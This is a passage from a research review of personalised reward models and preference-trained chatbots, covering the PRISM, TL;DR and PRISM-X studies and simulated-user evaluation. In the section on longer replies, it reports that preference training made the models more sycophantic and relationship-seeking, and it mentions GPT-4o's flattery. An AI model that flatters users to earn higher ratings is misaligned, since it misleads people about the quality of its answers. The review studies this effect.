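| Meta Reward Modeling, PRISM | From about 3 conversations | 64.2% | 64.9% | 64.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, TL;DR | 50 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 69.0% |
| VRF, PRISM | About 10 | 60.2% | 61.6% | 62.1% |
| VRF, TL;DR | 50 | 60.4% | 62.4% | 63.3% |

The TL;DR results are for 150 labels from each training user. The Meta Reward Modeling figures come from the version built on an older public reward model, which makes the comparison with the pooled model fairer. Using a newer reward model raised accuracy for new users to 65.2% on PRISM and 69.8% on TL;DR, but part of that increase comes from the better starting model.

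The gains over the pooled models are between 0.7 and 2.0 percentage points. Many other methods had smaller gains or none. In the PRISM tests by Cai and colleagues, only one of the six rival personalised methods beat the pooled model on new users, by 0.3 points.

The models worked almost as well for new users as for training users, and in one of these studies slightly better. This is limited evidence that they would adapt to people unlike the training users, because the researchers randomly split a single pool of people into the two groups. On TL;DR, each group had only 20 people, all paid annotators who had followed the same instructions.

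Eldagla and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion. Their method splits each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part, so they could test what the personal part contributed by switching it off. They trained it on 140 people from Community Alignment, then adapted it to 60 others using 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons from each. Adaptation was never more accurate than the shared part alone, and with five comparisons it reduced accuracy by 1.2 points. But the shared part predicted the new users' choices 2.9 points better than the general reward model the researchers had started from.

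One test of personalisation is to predict a person's choices with weights fitted to someone else, chosen at random. In both the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, the other person's weights worked about as well as the person's own. With simulated users, a person's own weights were 40 points more accurate. Comparing a personalised model with a pooled one can't show whether the weights capture individual preferences, because the personalised model may do better by learning better shared features. Studies that report a gain from personalisation should therefore include this test.

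To check whether the method had missed real differences, the researchers planted strong opposing preferences in PRISM's data, and accuracy on them rose from 54% to 83%. The data therefore had enough comparisons per person for the method to detect a strong, simple difference, but it could have missed weaker or more complicated ones. All the features also came from one general reward model, which may have discarded details that matter only to some people. Lee, Kweon and colleagues retrained the whole underlying model, which may be why they found larger gains.

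A formatting error inflated some earlier results. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with LoRe stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list. The rejected responses therefore reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks, so it could identify them without learning anything about preferences. After the correction, accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%. The results for LoRe in the other two studies show no sign of this error. On PRISM, LoRe scored 63.1% and 59.7% for new users, slightly below the pooled model each time.

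### Starting with no judgments at all

A user who has just signed up has made no comparisons. Recommendation systems face the same difficulty, known as the cold-start problem. With no other information, the best a developer can do is use the shared scores. In the Community Alignment experiment, these were as useful for new people as for those in the training data.

Some users have left other text that a model could learn from, such as reviews or earlier questions. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a system that ranks candidate texts using only what a user has written, with no preference labels. On three datasets, drawn from Amazon, Yelp and Google, it did as well as VPL, which had labelled comparisons from each user. The test measured how closely the selected text's wording matched a reference text, so the result may not hold if people judged the texts instead.

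*Personalized RewardBench* provides users' past questions instead of their judgments. It contains 2,830 new questions, each from a different person, about the arts, lifestyle or society. For each question, an AI model wrote one answer that met the person's stated criteria and one that avoided them. Among the 22 reward models in the main comparison, the highest accuracy in any subject was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle questions.

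In the main comparison, the models did not see the users' histories, so they could judge answers only by general quality. The rejected answers were slightly worse, with people rating them between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, compared with 4.9 or more for the chosen ones.

A person's earlier questions show what they are interested in, but not necessarily what kind of answer they like, and adding this history did not reliably help. General reward models became less accurate when the prompt included ten of a user's past questions and their accompanying descriptions. Training a separate model to turn the history into likely criteria restored the lost accuracy and often improved on it. For reward models trained for personalisation, the results depended on the method and model size. The history raised VPL's accuracy on lifestyle questions from 67.3% to 70.5% with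 an 8-billion-parameter model, but lowered an ordinary Bradley–Terry model's from 71.2% to 68.6% with 3 billion parameters.

### People who don't fit the features

A new user may care about something that none of the basis functions measures. If the functions capture only brevity and warmth, no choice of weights can describe someone who mainly wants sources. More labels from that person wouldn't help, because the developer would have to change the functions. Prototype methods have a similar limitation, because they assign every user to the nearest group, however far away it is.

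Random splits of one dataset can't test whether a model adapts to users with different tastes, because the new users have much the same range of tastes as the training users. Using a different dataset is a harder test. When Eldagla and colleagues applied the shared scoring learned from PRISM to Community Alignment, it did worse than the general reward model they had started from. The prompts and answers had changed as well as the people, so different tastes may not fully explain the result.

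Cai and colleagues tried to protect people whom the model predicts badly. During training, they multiply each user's loss by

sigmoid((loss − threshold) / 0.5),

where the threshold is set so that half the users in each batch are above it. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below gets 0.27. The effect was small. Among the tenth of new PRISM users with the lowest accuracy, the average rose from 37.2% to 37.9%.

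An accuracy of 38% may be mostly bad luck, even though guessing would give 50%. If a model were right 65% of the time for everybody, and each person had nine test comparisons, the bottom tenth would still average about 37% by chance. To identify users whom a model serves poorly, researchers need many more test judgments from each person, or a second set from those who scored lowest.

### Tastes that change with the situation

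Fixed weights can't represent a person whose trade-offs change with the situation. Someone might want short answers while driving and long ones in the evening. If that person's past choices are split evenly between the two situations, the estimated weight on length will be close to zero, and the model will predict no length preference in either. VRF's measure of uncertainty may not reveal the problem, because its combined variance, 1/(1/v1 + 1/v2 + …), falls with each added comparison even if the comparisons conflict.

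P-GenRM writes a new user profile for each request. When one PRISM user asked for music recommendations, its criteria gave 10% of the weight to creativity and 10% to variety. When the same person asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, it dropped both and gave 15% to exploring several philosophical viewpoints. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, this approach predicted 63.9% of choices on PRISM, compared with 58.5% for a fixed profile. The improvement was smaller on Chatbot Arena, from 67.7% to 69.1%. P-GenRM's approach also has the judge write weighted criteria, which could account for some of the difference.

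Irrelevant details in a user's profile can make a model perform worse. In *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model cut a general written profile down to what mattered for a particular task. Across 13 tasks and three models, the shortened profiles retained 23% of the original text on average and raised scores by 3.8 points. In one example, the user's old college injury was closely connected to the question, but other details in the profile, such as a community-oriented approach, led GPT-5 to a worse answer. The study tested models' answers and predictions, not reward models, but irrelevant details could also affect a reward model that reads a written profile.

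A user's tastes can also change over time. Cai and colleagues note that their method assumes tastes stay the same, and that current benchmarks mostly record a person's preferences at a single point in time. A developer could give more weight to recent choices, but that leaves fewer useful labels from each person.

### More people or more labels from each?

A developer who can pay for 6,000 comparisons could collect 10 from each of 600 people or 300 from each of 20. Including more people should reveal a wider range of tastes and so produce better basis functions, while collecting more comparisons from each person makes it easier to distinguish a lasting taste from a careless choice.

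The existing datasets are close to these two extremes. In the VRF experiments, PRISM provided about 9 training comparisons from each of 623 people, and TL;DR provided 100 or 150 from each of 20. The gain over the pooled model was slightly larger on TL;DR, but new users there also gave five times as many labels, and the task was different. None of these studies kept the total number of comparisons fixed while varying the number of people, so they don't show which balance is best.

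In the TL;DR results, going from 100 to 150 labels from each of the same 20 people, or from 2,000 comparisons to 3,000, raised accuracy on new users from 69.0% to 69.5% for Meta Reward Modeling and from 67.8% to 68.2% for the pooled model. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from having more data in general. In the tests by Lee, Kweon and colleagues, the same increase raised the pooled model's accuracy from 59.0% to 60.4% and left LoRe's at 61.0%. For groups like this one, with similar people doing a single task, recruiting more people looks like a better use of money than collecting more labels from each person, though nobody has tested it directly.

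The developer has to collect a new set of labels from every user. At about a minute per comparison, the rate measured for chatbot responses, 10 labels would take about ten minutes and 50 would take about 50 minutes. On the evidence so far, those labels add at most about two correct predictions in every hundred. Few users would agree to nearly an hour of unpaid comparisons for that improvement, so a practical system would probably have to learn from choices and corrections that people make anyway.

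## Do the gains from personal adaptation hold up with real people?

People prefer models adapted to them, but most of the benefit comes from training on everyone's feedback. In PRISM-X, a large blind test, people rated models adapted to them 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale than a generic model. A pooled model, trained on the same feedback without information about who gave it, scored 4.3 points higher than the generic one. These ratings measure whether people like what an adapted model writes, while the accuracy figures in the previous section measure how well a model predicts choices between existing answers.

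### How the four models used people's feedback

Kirk and colleagues invited back people who had rated AI answers for the original PRISM dataset in late 2023. Of the 1,500 participants, 530 returned in September 2025, about 22 months later. They had been born in 52 countries. Each of them compared four models:

- The generic model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no further training.
- The pooled model was the same Llama after direct preference optimisation (DPO) on all the PRISM ratings.
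- The personalised model trained on those ratings too, but also received a code for the person it was serving.
- The prompted model had a description of the person in its instructions. For some participants this gave only facts such as age and employment, and for others it included a summary of their earlier choices.

The personalised model used a method called P-DPO, which represents each person by an embedding, a set of numbers learned in training:

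embedding of user u = w_u1·V1 + w_u2·V2 + … + w_u10·V10.

The ten components V1 to V10 are the same for everybody, and only the weights are personal, much as in the reward models of the previous section. The embedding takes up the space of ten tokens and goes in front of the user's message. It influences the response directly, with no reward model in between. Training minimises

α × (DPO loss with the user's embedding) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with a generic embedding),

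with α set to 0.5. The generic embedding captures what the training users have in common and serves as the fallback for new users.

Participants talked about a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. For each topic they wrote one opening message, saw a reply from each of four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and said what they would pay for a weekly subscription.

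### Most of the gain came from pooled training

| Measure | Personalised | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening reply | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Rating out of 100, compared with the generic model | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
| Weekly price, compared with the generic model | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |

Personalisation raised the rating by about 1.46 points and a hypothetical price by 10 cents. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a participant would rank the personalised model above the pooled one 51% of the time, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points.

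The 1.46-point difference is statistically significant, but this result depends on how the analysis handles technical failures. Models sometimes showed an error message instead of a reply, and the pooled model did so most often. A failure on the opening reply lowered a model's score by about 56 points, which the main analysis adjusts for. Dropping the failed conversations instead reduces the difference to 0.9 points, dropping every trial with a failure reduces it to 0.7, and dropping every participant who saw a failure reduces it to 0.4. The standard error is about 0.7 points, so chance could explain differences this small. The personalised model's lead over the generic one stays at about 6 points in all of these analyses.

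Even a real difference between the models might not come from fitting individuals. Eldagla and colleagues checked this for reward models by giving people someone else's weights, but none of the four models in this study used another participant's embedding. Participants picked the opening reply that felt most personalised to them, and 79% of the time it was the one they liked best. They picked the pooled model's reply as most personalised almost as often as the personalised model's, although the pooled model had no information about them, so people may call an answer personalised mainly because they like it.

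Kirk and colleagues suggest that people's preferences overlap enough for most people to benefit from pooled training. The pooled model may also adapt to people through their questions. If people who ask about a subject tend to like a certain kind of answer, the model can learn this without knowing who is asking. This effect would be strongest if participants returned to the subjects they had discussed in 2023.

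The prompted model did worse than the generic one, even though it had a written description of the user. Many commercial chatbots personalise their answers this way, but with much stronger models. The researchers tested only Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters and did not optimise the prompts, so they don't conclude that prompting fails in general.

### Nobody tested the model as a new user

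All 530 judges had supplied training data, and Kirk and colleagues report no held-out group. The study shows that a model trained on someone's ratings can still please that person two years later. The advantage also extended to emotional wellbeing, which the original study did not cover. The study doesn't measure how well the personalised model works for a new user, because nobody judged the answers it gives with the generic embedding.

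The pooled model provides better evidence about new users. Each participant contributed on average about one in 1,500 of its training ratings, so removing one person's ratings would probably change it little. Its 4.33-point gain should therefore carry over to people much like those in PRISM. It may not carry over to people from a different population, or to people who would not come back for a second study.

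### Preferences two years later

Personal adaptation is worth more if people's tastes last. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the few sentences they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave, and 92% agreed that these statements still represented their preferences. Just under half edited their statements, changing about 120 characters on average. Over the same period, the share who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%.

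Of the 20 kinds of preference in the statements, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

This kind of stability is fairly easy to achieve. People may agree with a statement because they recognise it as their own, and someone can want honest, polite answers for years while changing their mind about length or tone. Single choices are much less stable, as the reversals in the three-day repeat test described earlier showed. An embedding learned from many ratings averages out some of that noise, but participants in the study did not judge their old pairs again, so the results can't distinguish changing tastes from careless answers.

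### Longer and more flattering replies

The pooled and personalised models wrote longer replies. Their opening replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 1.57. At that rate, the 49-character difference between the pooled and generic models would multiply the odds by about 1.25 (1.57^0.49), which is most of the pooled model's advantage.

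| Advantage over the generic model | Personalised | Personalised, adjusted for length | Pooled | Pooled, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the favourite opening reply | 1.46 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | 1.70 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 1.19 |
| Rating, in points | 5.78 | 3.26 | 4.33 | 2.54 |

Kirk and colleagues conclude that individual personalisation has benefits beyond length, because the personalised model stays ahead of the generic one after adjusting for length. But that lead includes the effect of pooled training. Compared with the pooled model, the personalised model is only 0.7 points ahead in the adjusted ratings and level in the odds of ranking first, though it keeps its small lead in the opening choice. The adjustment for whole conversations may also remove some of the real benefit, since people who enjoy talking to a model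 may talk for longer and so receive more text.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 grade the conversations for other traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Preference training raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool) by 0.63, and specificity by 0.46. With length held constant, each additional point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, compared with 1.11 for relationship-seeking and 4.88 for specificity. Multiplying each trait's increase by its associated difference in rating suggests that specificity added about 2.2 points to the ratings, while sycophancy and relationship-seeking together added about 1.8.

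These are correlations, and the user and the model may influence each other. When either became more flattering or agreeable, the other tended to do the same in the next message. Still, the result fits OpenAI's suspicion that user ratings had encouraged GPT-4o's flattery. The experiment lasted 52 minutes on average, so it can't show whether people are better off with such a model after months of use.

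People may not notice how much a chatbot is adapting to them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants could not tell whether their chatbot was personalised. They rated the personalised and standard versions about equally sycophantic, at 4.4 and 4.6 on a nine-point scale. They sensed that the chatbot's opinions had moved closer to their own, but by much less than the researchers measured.

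### Behaviour and stated preference

The models people said they preferred were often not the ones they spent most effort on. In 72% of cases, the model a person rated highest was also the one they would pay most for. But when Kirk and colleagues compared these stated preferences with behaviour, such as which model people wrote to first or how much they wrote, the top model matched only about 30–39% of the time, compared with roughly 25% by chance.

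The ratings could still be right. Participants had to talk to all four models, so they may have written more to one because it misunderstood them or because they hadn't yet made up their minds. The conversations also lasted only a few minutes, so behaviour in them may be weak evidence of which model someone would use every day. But training on engagement could produce a different model from training on ratings.

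People were also less comfortable with learning from behaviour. On average, they scored the acceptability of methods that use ratings or written instructions at 74 out of 100, and methods that infer preferences from other information at 53. Using full chat histories scored about 64, and using facial expressions or eye movements about 36. Ratings are among the methods people accept most, but they take the most effort from the user.

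### Other trials with real people

Few researchers test personalisation on the people it is meant for. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, reviewed 31 personalisation papers from a major language-processing conference in 2025 and found that only two included a study with real end users.

Balepur and colleagues built a tool that writes research reports tailored to a scientist's interests. When they tested it on simulated users, an AI judge chose its personalised suggestions over generic ones more than 90% of the time. Five people in a pilot study liked the two kinds about equally, although all five preferred the finished personalised report. In interviews, 21 other people found 73% of the tool's profiles, suggestions and reports satisfactory. They also identified nine kinds of error that the automatic tests had missed, including profiles that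 overstated a person's expertise. None of the AI judges used to predict these people's satisfaction did better than always giving the most common answer.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used real people's conversations to list facts about them, then had five models write answers using the relevant facts. Three human annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than generic ones. Even the best models scored only slightly above neutral. A common mistake was to infer too much from one conversation, such as deciding that someone was learning French because they had asked for a translation. The annotators were not the users, so they could recognise an awkward answer but might have missed one that suited the user well.

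*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reports a more favourable result for an assistant trained on simulated people and tested on real ones. Participants preferred its personalised response to a non-personalised one in 62% of comparisons, close to PRISM-X's estimate of 59% for its personalised model against the generic one. But PRISM-X's pooled model reached 58% against the same generic model, so a preference over a non-personalised model doesn't show that individual adaptation was responsible.

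### Simulated users get the average right and the person wrong

Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's background, values and stated preferences. GPT-4o held its own conversations with the four models in one version and read the participant's real conversations in the other. The table shows how often it named the participant's favourite model.

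| Basis for naming the favourite | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings from the same trial | 68.8% |

The simulated users that held their own conversations were right no more often than if they had always named the personalised model, which would have been right about a third of the time. Yet their overall ranking put all four models in the right order. The simulated users that read the real conversations reversed the top two, placing the pooled model just ahead of the personalised one.

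Averages can be right even when individual judgments are poor, because some errors cancel out. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model it saw first as the best in 45% of trials and the one it saw last in only 7%. The order was random, so this bias benefited every model equally. Real people had only a slight bias towards the model on the far right of the screen.

Other errors don't cancel out. The simulated users wrote polished messages, agreed with the models far more than people did and repeated details from their profiles. They discussed remote work and universal basic income, while real participants also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. The models flattered the simulated users more than they flattered real people, and expressed stronger opinions to them. A developer who measured flattery this way would be measuring how the models respond to GPT-4o, which played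 the users, rather than how they respond to people.

The same problem appears when AI agents carry out tasks for users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people and reports that the simulators were too cooperative and gave more positive feedback than people did. No single correction would fix the results, because simulated users can make success rates too low as well as too high. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents failed every task in the hardest group with simulated users but succeeded 31% of the time with people in the US. On a group of moderately difficult tasks, they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39% with people.

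Better simulators narrow the gap. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), improved personas raised the overlap between simulated and real behaviour from 56% to 79%. GPT-4o was already an old model by the time of PRISM-X, so newer simulators may do better there too. However, matching the range of behaviour in a population is easier than predicting what one person will prefer.

Personalisation methods need that knowledge of individuals, so success with simulated users is weak evidence that they work with real people. A simulated person has a written set of tastes and expresses them consistently, which makes those tastes easier to learn. The scoring may also reward something people care little about. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with 100 synthetic users, in which an AI judge scores answers partly on whether they mention the preferences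 they use. When Zhang and colleagues tested such mentions, several AI judges gave higher marks to answers that included them, but people's ratings hardly changed.

Simulations can still help developers find bugs, discard methods that fail even under easy conditions, and suggest effects worth testing on people. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) rewrote programming tasks to suit a simulated beginner, and one model's win rate against another rose from 3% to 77%. AI judges chose the winners, so the next step would be to have real beginners choose instead.

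The cost of testing on people limits what researchers try. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a test with 960 crowdworkers that covered only food and images because of the cost. But it can be modest compared with the price of training data. The 530 people in PRISM-X each earned £12 an hour for 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in total, not counting the original study or the recruitment platform's fees. An 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between the personalised and pooled models would require about 1,900 people, or roughly £20,000 in pay.
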